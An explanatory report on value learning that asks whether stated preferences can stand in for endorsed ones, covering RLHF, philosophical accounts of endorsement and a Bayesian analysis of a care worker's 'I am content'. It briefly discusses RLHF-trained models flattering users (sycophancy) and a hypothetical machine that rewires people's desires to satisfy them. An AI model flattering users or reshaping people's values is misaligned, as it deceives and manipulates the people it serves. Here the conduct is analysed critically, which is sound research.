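# Whether stated preferences can stand in for endorsed preferences in value learning

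## Stated, revealed and endorsed preferences

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people value from evidence, such as what they say, what they choose and how they rate things, and act on what they infer. Researchers pursue it because nobody knows how to write down everything a person cares about in a form that a machine could safely pursue, and small errors in such a description can lead to bad results. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, describes the most far-reaching version. In it, a system learns an explicit utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better) from human behaviour and then maximises it, in the hope of doing better for people than they could do for themselves. Systems in everyday use have more modest aims, such as learning which answer a user would rate more highly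 or which post a user will stop to read.

Every version of value learning infers what a person wants from something observable, such as a click or a "yes". People say yes for many reasons, and they do not always endorse the wants they report.

### From a person's answer to a system's action

A value-learning pipeline has three stages. First, a person speaks, chooses or gives a rating. A model then infers a reward from that evidence. The reward is a number for each possible outcome, which should be higher the more the person wants that outcome. Finally, a system acts to bring about outcomes with a high reward.

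The middle stage needs an assumption about how wants produce behaviour. The most common one goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write as follows:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c))

Here P(c) is the probability that the person makes choice c, EU(c) is the expected utility of that choice, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and β = 1, a person picks option A about 73% of the time if it is worth one unit more than option B, and about 95% of the time if it is worth three units more. A learner runs this calculation backwards, using how often people choose A to infer how much more they value it than B.

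Researchers have extended this formula from actions to direct comparisons and sentences, so a remark such as "I'm happy with this" can be included in much the same way as a purchase. The formula allows for random mistakes, but in its basic form it has no term for people who always err in the same direction or who give the answer someone else wants to hear.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known application of the pipeline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions, since a raw model only continues the text it receives. They then show people alternative answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a single score for how good people would find it.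 Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt answer would be to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while a warmer one would begin by acknowledging the stress. Neither is incorrect, and training a model to favour one of them requires people's comparisons. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training, and judgements by other AI models have replaced some of the human ones, but according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

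The reward model is used in place of the raters to score far more answers than they saw, so any fault in their judgements carries over to those scores. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind the procedure: each rater has a preference about the answer, the rating task captures that preference, and combining the ratings of people who disagree recovers a true signal. They accept that the procedure works reasonably well when raters agree on what they are judging, already hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one meet these conditions, but questions about harm, political neutrality or emotional support often do not.

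### Three kinds of preference

As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, "preference" can mean a disposition to choose one option over another, a greater liking for that option, or an all-things-considered judgement in its favour. The terms "stated", "revealed" and "endorsed" preferences help to keep these meanings apart.

A *stated preference* is what a person says they want or approve of, including a rating or a "yes". *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies the term to language models, notes that such statements tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers. A *revealed preference* is what a person's choices suggest they want. An *endorsed preference* is one the person stands behind when they consider it. Accounts differ on what this requires. In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), for instance, the test is whether the person still supports a course of events when judging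 it by their later preferences.

The line between stated and revealed preferences is not sharp. Picking the better of two chatbot answers looks like a choice, but the rater does not have to live with the answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count such comparisons as stated preferences, while Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes training on preference data as using revealed ones. In this report, ratings count as stated preferences because the rater is reporting a judgement.

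Stated and revealed preferences can differ on social media. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked whether the user wanted to see more tweets like each one. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform under this ranking, so their behaviour seemed to favour it. Yet the users did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

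Milli and colleagues regard users' survey answers as more reflective than their clicks, which is plausible, but their study did not test whether users would stand by those answers. When they built a feed from tweets that users said they valued, it contained less anger and hostility, and possibly more content that agreed with users' existing views. A later study of young American adults, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), also found promise in ranking by stated preferences as a complement to engagement. Its participants thought engagement metrics survive because of platforms' incentives, not because of what users value.

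A stated preference can also reflect no endorsed preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a stock offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Each score is a stated preference, and a reward model could learn from all three, but they could not all reflect a settled view. This is an extreme case, which the researchers found by searching for inconsistent ratings, and little depends on how a greeting is rated. More often, perhaps, a person has a settled preference but doesn't express it accurately. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and ends up with an extremely long layover.

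Addiction is the standard example of a gap between revealed and endorsed preferences. Someone may buy cigarettes every day and wish, whenever they think about it, that they did not want them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists addiction among the reasons people choose things that harm them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which the AI company Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, makes a similar distinction between returning to something out of compulsion and returning to a friend who adds real value to one's life. It accepts a user's reliance on the model where the user "would endorse on reflection" that reliance. Endorsement is thus already a stated standard for a commercial system, although the standard does not include a way to measure it.

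Choices may still be the better evidence for some purposes. Ellis and Huang had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and then choose between 13 new pairs themselves. An agent that saw only a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, against 71% for an agent that saw only the written instructions, and two past choices were enough to match the instructions. Much of the gap came from the difficulty of putting a preference into words, since instructions that an AI wrote in the subjects' place did about as well as the choices. Subjects also did no better than chance at picking the more accurate agent. However, the study measured accuracy against what people went on to choose, so correctly predicting a choice that the subject regretted would still count as a success.

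### What a system could aim at

If the three kinds of preference can diverge, a designer has to decide which, if any, a system should serve. Gabriel lists six possible targets for alignment (making an AI system act according to human values) and finds a difficulty with each.

| Target | What the system does | A difficulty that Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Literal obedience, as when King Midas got the gold he asked for |
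| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | Intentions can be misinformed, irrational or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and people make bad choices |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | The system has to correct the preferences it observes, and harmful wishes can survive full information |
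| Interest or well-being | What is best for the person, objectively speaking | A person may have no right to what is in their interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | People disagree about the values and about who should choose them |

Gabriel favours the last, in the form of principles that combine elements of the others.

The table has no separate row for stated preferences. They belong mainly with the first two targets, instructions and intentions, because an instruction is one kind of statement and a statement is usually the best evidence of an intention. They do not belong with revealed preferences, which Gabriel says appear through behaviour "rather than through expressed opinion". A remark like "I am content" fits none of these rows neatly, because the speaker is reporting an attitude and not requesting anything. A system that leaves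 things alone because of the remark is treating a report as an instruction.

Endorsed preferences are closest to informed preferences, since both allow that a person's first answer about what they want may be wrong. But an informed preference is what a person would want with better knowledge and reasoning, whereas people can endorse a preference they already have while knowing rather little. Endorsement also differs from well-being, since a mountaineer may endorse a preference that is bad for their health. Gabriel uses the term "reflective endorsement" differently, to mean the support that principles governing AI should be able to win from people with different moral beliefs.

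### The care worker's answer

In a hypothetical case, a home-care worker has been on call every night for years. Her employer uses an AI scheduling assistant to draw up the rota and ask staff about their hours. When it asks how she finds the night duty, she says she is content.

Her stated preference is clear. Her behaviour agrees with it, since she has kept taking the calls, but that is weak evidence if she would have lost her job by refusing. We don't know whether she endorses the arrangement, and what the assistant does next depends on the target its designers chose. An assistant that only follows instructions has none to act on. One that serves revealed preferences would keep her on nights. One that serves informed preferences would have to estimate what she would say if she knew what other rotas were possible. One that serves her well-being would look at her sleep and might take her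 off nights despite her answer.

There are two reasons to doubt her reply. She may have grown so used to the work that she no longer notices what troubled her in the first months, or no longer thinks of undisturbed nights as something she could have. Her answer may also be guarded, because the employer who sets her hours may read what she tells the assistant. *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes the operator, typically a business that builds a service on the model, from the user who talks to it. By default, the model trusts the operator somewhat more, but it also allows for the possibility that the user cannot see the operator's instructions. Here the care worker is the user and her employer is the operator, and she may have no way to check where her answer goes.

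The same doubt can arise about the data used in RLHF. Professional raters produce much of it under detailed guidelines. Lambert lists as open questions how the workplace affects their judgements and whether they follow the instructions or their own values.

These doubts call for different remedies. A credible promise of confidentiality would help if she is afraid of her employer, but if she has grown used to working nights, she will sincerely give the same answer in private. A few months on day shifts might help her see what she had stopped noticing, but not make her speak more freely. Neither doubt shows that her answer is wrong, since she may be one of the people who like working at night.

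Her answer raises three separate questions: whether it reports a preference she actually has, whether she endorses that preference, and whether the assistant should act on it. She may sincerely say she is content and yet, on reflection, regard the feeling as resignation. Even if she endorses the preference, the assistant may have reason not to act on it, because an exhausted carer can put a client at risk. The assistant might also have reason to respect a preference she does not fully endorse, because her working life is hers to decide. Askell and colleagues ask their model to weigh both a user's right to make such decisions and the user's long-term well-being, which may conflict in this case.

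A learner that accepts what she says she wants answers all three questions at once. The discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?* contains a similar proposal, in which a system would first learn how people say they want their lives to go, then work out the rest of their values. According to a reply there, the proposal assumes that everything people do may be mistaken except what they say about how they want their lives to go, and this assumption is better than most but could still be false.

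## What it takes to endorse a preference

Philosophers mostly discuss endorsement in work on free will and personal autonomy, where they try to explain what makes a desire a person's own. Someone who acts on a craving or a phobia has the desire, but may feel that it does not represent them. A common answer, set out in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, is that a desire is one's own if one endorses it after critical reflection. This leaves open what endorsing involves, which philosophers have tried to explain by the person's attitude to the desire, how the desire arose, what the person would want if better informed, or what the person thinks of the desire later.

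Most of these writers had other purposes, such as explaining moral responsibility or defining a person's good, and few were thinking about AI. Their conditions can still be used to test whether a stated preference is endorsed, although they give different results.

### Wanting to be moved by a desire

The best-known account is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A second-order desire is not enough for endorsement. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving for the drug, to understand them better, without wanting to take it. Frankfurt therefore defines a narrower attitude, the *second-order volition*, in which a person wants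 a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Someone who wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on their work has such a volition. Through it, people identify with one of their desires and make it more truly their own.

Frankfurt describes three narcotics addicts with the same physical addiction. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does. It never does, and he can fairly say that the craving moves him against his will. The wanton addict may feel the same conflict but does not care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade.

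All three addicts take the drug, so a system that learned only from their behaviour would infer the same preference for each. On Frankfurt's account, only the willing addict endorses that preference. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) uses the example of an addict who wishes not to want the drug to argue that utility functions define human values poorly. Such a function treats whatever produced a choice as a black box, so it has difficulty with a person's internal conflicts.

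Frankfurt's condition is easier to meet than it may sound. People can form second-order volitions without deliberating, capriciously, or for bad reasons. They also don't need to have been able to act otherwise. The willing addict could not have stopped, but Frankfurt still thinks he takes the drug of his own free will, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. On this view, the care worker could endorse her night duty even if she never had a real chance to refuse it.

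Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order volition is only another desire. It adds to the number of conflicting desires without giving any of them special authority, and a person might care as little about their second-order desires as the wanton addict cares about his craving. If a desire needs support from a higher-order desire, that higher-order desire seems to need support too.

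Frankfurt had foreseen this regress. He wrote that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and no further question arises. A person who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate need not ask whether they want to want this. Watson found this reply unhelpful. He argued that the stopping point is arbitrary if "decisive" only means that the person refuses to go on to higher orders, and that if the commitment is what matters, the orders of desire are not the basic idea.

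Frankfurt kept revising the account. John Christman's *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988) reports that in 1987 Frankfurt described an endorsement as decisive if the person believes that no further accurate inquiry would require them to change their mind. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) summarises a version in which the person must be satisfied with the higher-order desire, meaning they have no still higher aversion to it. Christman objects to the 1987 version that a hypnotist could plant a desire together with an instruction to keep identifying with it, even after the person learns of the hypnosis. The victim would have no reservations. The case seems equally damaging to the satisfaction test, since the hypnotist could also remove any aversion.

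Watson replaces the orders of desire with a distinction between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash the racquet into the opponent's face without thinking that doing so would be good in any way. For Watson, people value the principles and ends that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make up a good and defensible life. He also thinks people usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, and seldom ask which of their desires they want to be moved by. This helps questionnaire designers, because the question about actions is much easier to answer.

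Watson admits that it is something of a fiction that most people have a coherent conception of the good. He also warns that habits can sound like values. A person brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong may, purely because of that upbringing, still feel an aversion to it and call it wicked, while seeing no justification for staying married. A learner that treated moral language as a sign of endorsement would wrongly conclude that this person endorses avoiding divorce.

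### How the desire arose

Frankfurt and Watson both examine a person's attitudes at one time and leave aside where those attitudes came from. Watson raises this problem in the introduction to *Free Will*, using the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people from birth to like the lives it has planned for them. These citizens might well have second-order volitions and act on them. Watson concedes that his own account has the same difficulty.

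Gerald Dworkin responded by adding a condition about influence. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), he holds that a person is autonomous if they identify with their desires, goals and values, and nothing has influenced this identification in a way that makes it alien to them. He calls this second condition *procedural independence*. Applying it requires separating influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them. Hypnosis subverts them and a good education presumably improves them, but many influences, such as years in a job with few alternatives, are harder to classify. Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999) draws on Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day* to argue that a person can meet both conditions and still clearly lack autonomy.

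In *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, Christman (1991) centres his account of freedom on how a person came to have their desires. He imagines a woman whose culture taught her that a wife should be humble and subservient, however unhappy it makes her. She moves to a place where women have many opportunities. Her husband abuses her but tells her she can leave whenever she likes, and she wants to stay. Only her own desires keep her from leaving, and she may have no second-order complaint about them. People who share Christman's conception of freedom would say that she is unfree because of how she came to have those desires.

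On his account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if four conditions hold:

1. The person was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed.
2. The person did not resist that development when attending to it, or would not have resisted it if they had attended to it.
3. The lack of resistance did not come from something that inhibits self-reflection, unless the person had autonomously chosen to be exposed to it.
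4. The person's reflection, and the set of desires it leads to, are minimally rational, which rules out inconsistencies and mistakes in logic.

These conditions avoid Frankfurt's regress because they require only the absence of things that cloud a person's thinking, such as drugs or emotional stress, rather than a further act of approval at each level. They also concern the process by which a desire forms, not the result. People may not want to fall in love with a certain person until it happens, but what matters for Christman is their attitude to how they came to be in love. The conditions can be strict even about small things. Someone who wants to sleep but would rather keep working does not count as autonomous with respect to the desire for sleep.

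Christman argues that people can be autonomous even though they did not choose their upbringing. Adults can look back on the practices of their parents and teachers and judge them separately from the preferences those practices produced. If a person would not want such practices to have shaped them, or if the conditioning was so manipulative that they cannot think about it clearly, they are not autonomous in that part of their character. Otherwise they are. Christman grants that these conditions are meant for adults whose childhoods were not manipulative, and that this is a highly artificial assumption.

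The reply deals well with the fact that people do not choose their parents, but it is less convincing against the related worry that people judge their upbringing by standards it gave them. The subservient wife may review her childhood and conclude that it was the right way to raise a girl. She then meets the condition of not resisting, so the verdict depends on whether her upbringing inhibited self-reflection. Christman's description suggests that it did, because she was never allowed to consider her emerging values in the light of reasonable alternatives. But many ordinary upbringings offer few alternatives, and the account does not specify how many are needed.

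The conditions are also hard to check in practice, because they concern causes that a person may not know about and a resistance that may never have been tested. Two people can report the same desire in the same words when only one of them meets the conditions, a point that also underlies the political theorist Jon Elster's contrast between sour grapes and deliberately reshaping one's character. A learner would need to know why a preference changed as well as what it is now. Christman later developed a condition of "non-alienation", but this too requires evidence about a person's past. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) assesses that condition as part of an approach that grew out of Frankfurt's and Dworkin's.

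### What a better-informed self would want

A person can have a sound history and a settled attitude and still want the wrong thing through ignorance. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make his condition worse. Railton imagines an improved Lonnie, with full information about his own body and circumstances and no failures of reasoning or imagination. The improved Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and that is what is good for him.

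In Railton's theory, the advisor considers what to want for the actual person, given that person's limits, not what the advisor would enjoy. A fully informed advisor has no use for a map but could still want a lost walker to look at one. The theory is about what is good for people, so it provides a test of endorsement only if we also assume that people endorse whatever this advisor would want for them.

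David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) stays closer to Frankfurt by keeping the second-order desire. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Those conditions chiefly require imagining as fully as possible what it would be like for the thing to be real, since someone may know all the facts about a quiet life or a dangerous one without grasping what living it would be like.

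These theories work best for simple mistakes of fact. They have trouble with choices between whole ways of life, because the advisor has to know what it is like to live each one. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that no single standpoint can include all that experience, because what some lives are like depends partly on not knowing others. Someone who tries life in an Amish community after decades in a big city will not experience it as someone who has known nothing else does. If the advisor lives through the possible lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how the later ones feel. Erasing the advisor's memory between lives would prevent this, but the memories would have to be restored for the comparison, and it is not clear that the advisor could then weigh them fairly.

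Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises a similar objection based on character. What a person gets out of a life depends on their temperament and concerns, so an advisor who appreciated every life would need traits that no one person could combine. Even if such an advisor were possible, the actual person might wonder why the preferences of someone so different should have any authority over them.

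The two objections show that "fully informed" has no clear meaning as a general standard, so a designer has to decide which information matters and how a person is to take it in. They do not show that more information is useless. The care worker would not need to have lived every possible life to judge between two work rotas.

The best-known proposal for building an AI around idealised preferences is coherent extrapolated volition. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his *volition*, meaning what he would want if he knew where the diamond was, is for box B. Yudkowsky extends this to everything humanity might want from a very powerful AI. The AI should act on what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like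 the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It should do so only where these extrapolated wishes agree, and it should extrapolate them as people would want.

The essay names three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when a person's future wish depends on chance. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when someone would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't get one. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would agree about the diamond as soon as he heard where it was, so the distance is short. If the distance were long, he would find his extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

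Yudkowsky partly answers the worry about authority by proposing that an extrapolated self should have less influence the more distant it is from the present person. Its power to demand things should shrink much faster than its power to warn against them. For example, if our distant selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, that is not a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. Agreement between people is also a matter of degree, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky added in the same text that rules like these perhaps did not belong in the AI's initial design.

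The central step remains undefined. The AI takes what it knows about Fred, does "something complicated", and arrives at his volition. Yudkowsky's essay does not settle how that step should compare lives that no one person could experience together, which was Sobel's problem. Yudkowsky also wrote that he might scrap the whole idea within a year. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) kept to the general approach in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommending theories of ideal preference as a promising basis for machine ethics. Sotala includes both works among the proposals that had not satisfactorily defined the human values an AI was supposed to learn.

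### What the later self affirms

On a retrospective account, a preference counts as endorsed if the person's later self affirms it. *Constructive Alignment* uses a test of this kind. Yudkowsky also uses one as one of his reasons for thinking that Fred should not get box A, since Fred would predictably regret choosing box A but be satisfied with having chosen box B.

The account works well for judgements made in the heat of the moment. Watson notes that a strong desire, like alcohol, can temporarily change what a person says is worthwhile, so that they approve of its object only while the desire lasts. Once calm, they are likely to regret having been influenced this way. Anger can have a similar effect. Yudkowsky's Fred at one point decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, when in fact he simply hates him. If Fred hated Steve less, he would be horrified at his earlier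 self.

Retrospect also has a practical advantage over idealisation, because a researcher can interview the same person again six months later, whereas nobody can interview a fully informed advisor.

But the later self may be a product of the thing it is judging. Christman's hypnosis victim would approve of the planted desire next week and next year. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an extremely powerful machine with the goal of satisfying as many human desires as possible. They think it could do better by rewiring people to want only to lie on the ground than by building a world that suits their present desires. Afterwards, the rewired people would presumably approve completely of the procedure. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the philosopher David Chalmers's warning against an AI that fulfils our values "by changing our values".

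Less drastic changes cause a milder version of the same problem. Fred's case is easy because he would regret one choice and be happy with the other. The care worker might be glad of night shifts after five more years of them, and just as glad of day shifts if she had moved to those instead. Her later approval would then support whichever rota the assistant gave her. In Yudkowsky's banana example, the person would complain either way, so later regret doesn't help to choose either. Hindsight helps to choose between two options only when the later selves, each judging the option it got, would reach different verdicts.

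Discarding the judgement of every later self whom the events have changed would go too far, because education, friendship and parenthood all change people, and their later views are often wiser. An account that relies on the later self's judgement therefore needs a way to tell which changes disqualify it, and the historical account is meant to supply one. But the historical account also relies on a later self, because Christman's reply about upbringing has the person look back, though Christman asks them about the process instead of the outcome and sets conditions on their state of mind when they answer. Formal objectives for AI that rate a course of events by the person's final preferences face the same difficulty, since the events can change those preferences.

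### Four questions for the care worker

Even if the care worker means it when she says she is content, we learn very little from her remark about what these accounts require. We cannot tell whether she wants to be moved by her contentment, where it came from, or whether she would still feel it after a few months of undisturbed sleep.

Her answer comes closest to counting as endorsement under the test of retrospect. She has worked nights for years, so when she says "I am content," she could be looking back and judging her decision to take the job. But habituation can distort this test more easily than the others. Her answer also does not settle whether, in another five years, she will be glad she stayed.

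| Account | Question for the care worker | Is a bare "I am content" enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy (Frankfurt) | Do you want the wish to keep working nights to be what moves you? | No. She may be content and still wish that she minded more. |
| History (Dworkin, Christman) | How did you come to feel this way, and do you object to how it happened? | No. Her answer contains nothing about causes. |
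| Idealisation (Railton, Lewis, Yudkowsky) | What would you want for yourself if you knew what the other rotas were like? | No, though it counts for more if she has worked other rotas. |
| Retrospect | Looking back, are you glad that you took on the nights? | Possibly, as a verdict on her past decision. It does not cover the years ahead. |

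## How much a statement of agreement tells a learner

The care worker may say she is content without endorsing her night duty, but her answer may still be some evidence that she endorses it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely she would have been to say the same thing if she didn't.

### The weight of one answer

Suppose the scheduling assistant asks whether she is happy to stay on nights, and she says yes. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, measures the weight of her answer by a *likelihood ratio*:

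P(yes | endorsed) / P(yes | not endorsed)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a "yes" from someone who endorses the arrangement divided by the probability of a "yes" from someone who doesn't. After hearing a "yes", the learner multiplies its prior odds that the person endorses the arrangement by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same, however warmly the person agreed.

Suppose, for illustration, that before asking, the assistant thinks she is as likely to endorse the arrangement as not. Among workers who know about the other rotas and can complain without fear, perhaps 90% of those who endorse nights would say yes, as would 30% of those who don't, out of haste or politeness. Among workers who are under pressure or have long been used to nights, the figures might be 95% and 85%.

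| Conditions | Answer | Probability if she endorses nights | Probability if she does not | Ratio | Probability of endorsement after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Yes | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Free | No | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Pressure or habituation | Yes | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 0.53 |
| Pressure or habituation | No | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

A "yes" given freely raises the probability that a worker endorses the arrangement from 0.5 to 0.75, but a "yes" under pressure raises it only to 0.53. Almost all of the difference comes from workers who do not endorse the arrangement. Pressure leads them to say yes because refusing could harm them, and habituation has the same effect because they no longer notice what they would object to. Checking that workers who endorse the arrangement say yes will not reveal the problem, since they do so in both conditions.

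A "no" under pressure still lowers the probability of endorsement to 0.25, so it is as strong as evidence against endorsement as a free "yes" is in favour. With these numbers, only one worker in ten would say no under pressure, compared with four in ten in free conditions. A system that ignored everything a pressured worker said would therefore discard the few informative answers.

The probability that she endorses nights also depends on how common endorsement is among workers. If only one worker in five endorses them, a free "yes" raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.43, so she still probably doesn't. The assistant also may not know whether she answered freely or under pressure. If it thinks the two are equally likely, whether or not she endorses nights, it should average the two rows for "yes". This gives a ratio of about 1.6, which raises a prior probability of 0.5 to 0.62.

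### The same answer five times

Suppose the assistant asks once a month and hears "yes" five times. A learner that assumes free conditions and independent answers multiplies the odds of endorsement by 3 for each "yes". The odds reach 243 to 1, a probability of 0.996.

But she may have decided once what to tell her employer and repeated it ever since. In that case, anyone who says yes in the first month says yes every month, whether or not they endorse the arrangement. Five yeses are then exactly as probable as one, so the correct figure under pressure is still 0.53. The learner wrongly assumed that her answers were both free and independent, and either mistake alone would have misled it. The correct figure would have been 0.75 if she had answered freely but her answers had a common cause, and about 0.64 if she had given five independent answers under pressure.

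Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study the same problem in the labels that people and AI models attach to training data. In their example, an RLHF annotator prefers the longer of two responses, and reviewers who also favor long responses confirm the choice. They prove that a learner that treats such confirmations as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Under some conditions, further checks of an existing label cannot distinguish a correct label from a shared bias, but asking someone for a new label sometimes can.

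Their method tracks the label and the bias together. When shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, it reduced the expected loss from errors and checking by 4.65% on average compared with a method that tracked the two separately. The gain is modest, but the advice to change the question is easy to follow. The assistant could ask the care worker to fill in a blank rota instead of asking a sixth time whether she is content. This would help unless she filled it in the way she thought her employer wanted.

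### A statement as a choice

A learner needs a model of the speaker to supply the two probabilities. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide the standard one. They treat every kind of feedback, from a demonstration to a spoken instruction, as a choice from a set of options, and apply the Boltzmann formula to it:

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

The sum runs over all the options c′ the person could have chosen, and r(c) is the reward of the outcome of option c. Using this formula therefore requires knowing what else the person could have said and what they expected each statement to bring about. For example, a robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water". But a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so, and a learner that compares the instruction with the alternatives can infer that the person wanted something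 else.

The care worker has two statements to choose from. Suppose she expects "I am content" to keep her on nights and "I am not content" to move her to days. Let D be how much better nights are for her than days, and set β to 1. Then:

P("content") = 1 / (1 + exp(−D))

If nights are worse for her by one unit, so that D = −1, she says she is content about 27% of the time. Now add a cost of dissent, k, such as her manager's displeasure, which she pays only if she complains:

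P("content") = 1 / (1 + exp(−(D + k)))

With k = 3, she says she is content about 88% of the time. A learner that hears this from 88% of many workers like her, and has no k in its model, will solve the first equation and get D = 2. It concludes that nights are better by two units when they are worse by one. In general, it infers D + k, so it mistakes all of the workers' reluctance to complain for a liking for the arrangement. The sign is wrong whenever k is greater than the dislike, and more data makes the estimate more precise without correcting it. In language models, later training can make this kind of error worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the models' tendency to flatter users to systematic bias in people's comparisons, which passes into the learned reward and which optimisation then amplifies.

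This model roughly matches the earlier numbers. A penalty of about 2.6 for saying "no" raises a 30% chance of "yes" to 85%, and a 90% chance to 99%, giving a ratio of 1.17. But a "no" becomes much stronger evidence against endorsement. The probability of endorsement would fall to about 0.05, because hardly anyone who liked nights would accept the penalty to deny it. The earlier figure of 0.25 allows for contented workers who say "no" because they misread the question or had a bad week. How far to trust a complaint made despite a penalty depends on how often that happens.

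If the learner knew k, it could subtract it, much as readers of recommendation letters discount the praise. In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2021) builds an economic model of this, in which speakers weigh the downside of misrepresenting their views against the esteem they gain. If everyone cares equally about esteem, public statements can exaggerate private views in a uniform way, and a listener who knows how much can recover the private views. If people differ enough in how much they care, the listener cannot tell a real enthusiast from someone eager for approval, and information is lost. A yes-or-no question makes this worse because people who already say yes cannot say it more strongly.

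Braghieri asked students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to rate their agreement with statements on sensitive political topics from 0 to 10. Some were promised anonymity, while others were given hints that fellow students might see their answers and names. The second group's answers were on average 0.24 standard deviations closer to the view that students considered socially acceptable. They also contained 25% to 50% less information about the students' characteristics and their behaviour when something was at stake, even for a listener who allowed for the social pressure. Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a Bocconi University article, that the published version of the study covered two campuses and put the loss at 30% to 50%. When nobody mentioned the pressure, other students who tried to guess their peers' private views took the public answers at face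 value.

A rough estimate of k is still better than none. In the care worker's case, if the true figure is 3, a learner that assumes k = 2 is wrong by one unit, while a learner that ignores k is wrong by three. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether this holds more generally. In the worst case it doesn't, because a tiny error in the model of the person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. But to construct such an error, they have to alter the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner observed. Under a smoothness condition, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. The condition is roughly that once an option becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it does not become attractive again as that reward rises further. Their experiments with simulated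 biases and with human players of a simple landing game supported the more hopeful result.

Leaving a bias out of the model can seriously impair learning. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew which kind of irrationality a simulated person had with learners that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the irrationality itself. Designers can add the biases they know about, including the pressure not to dissent, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such a list could miss important ones.

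### Why more observation does not settle it

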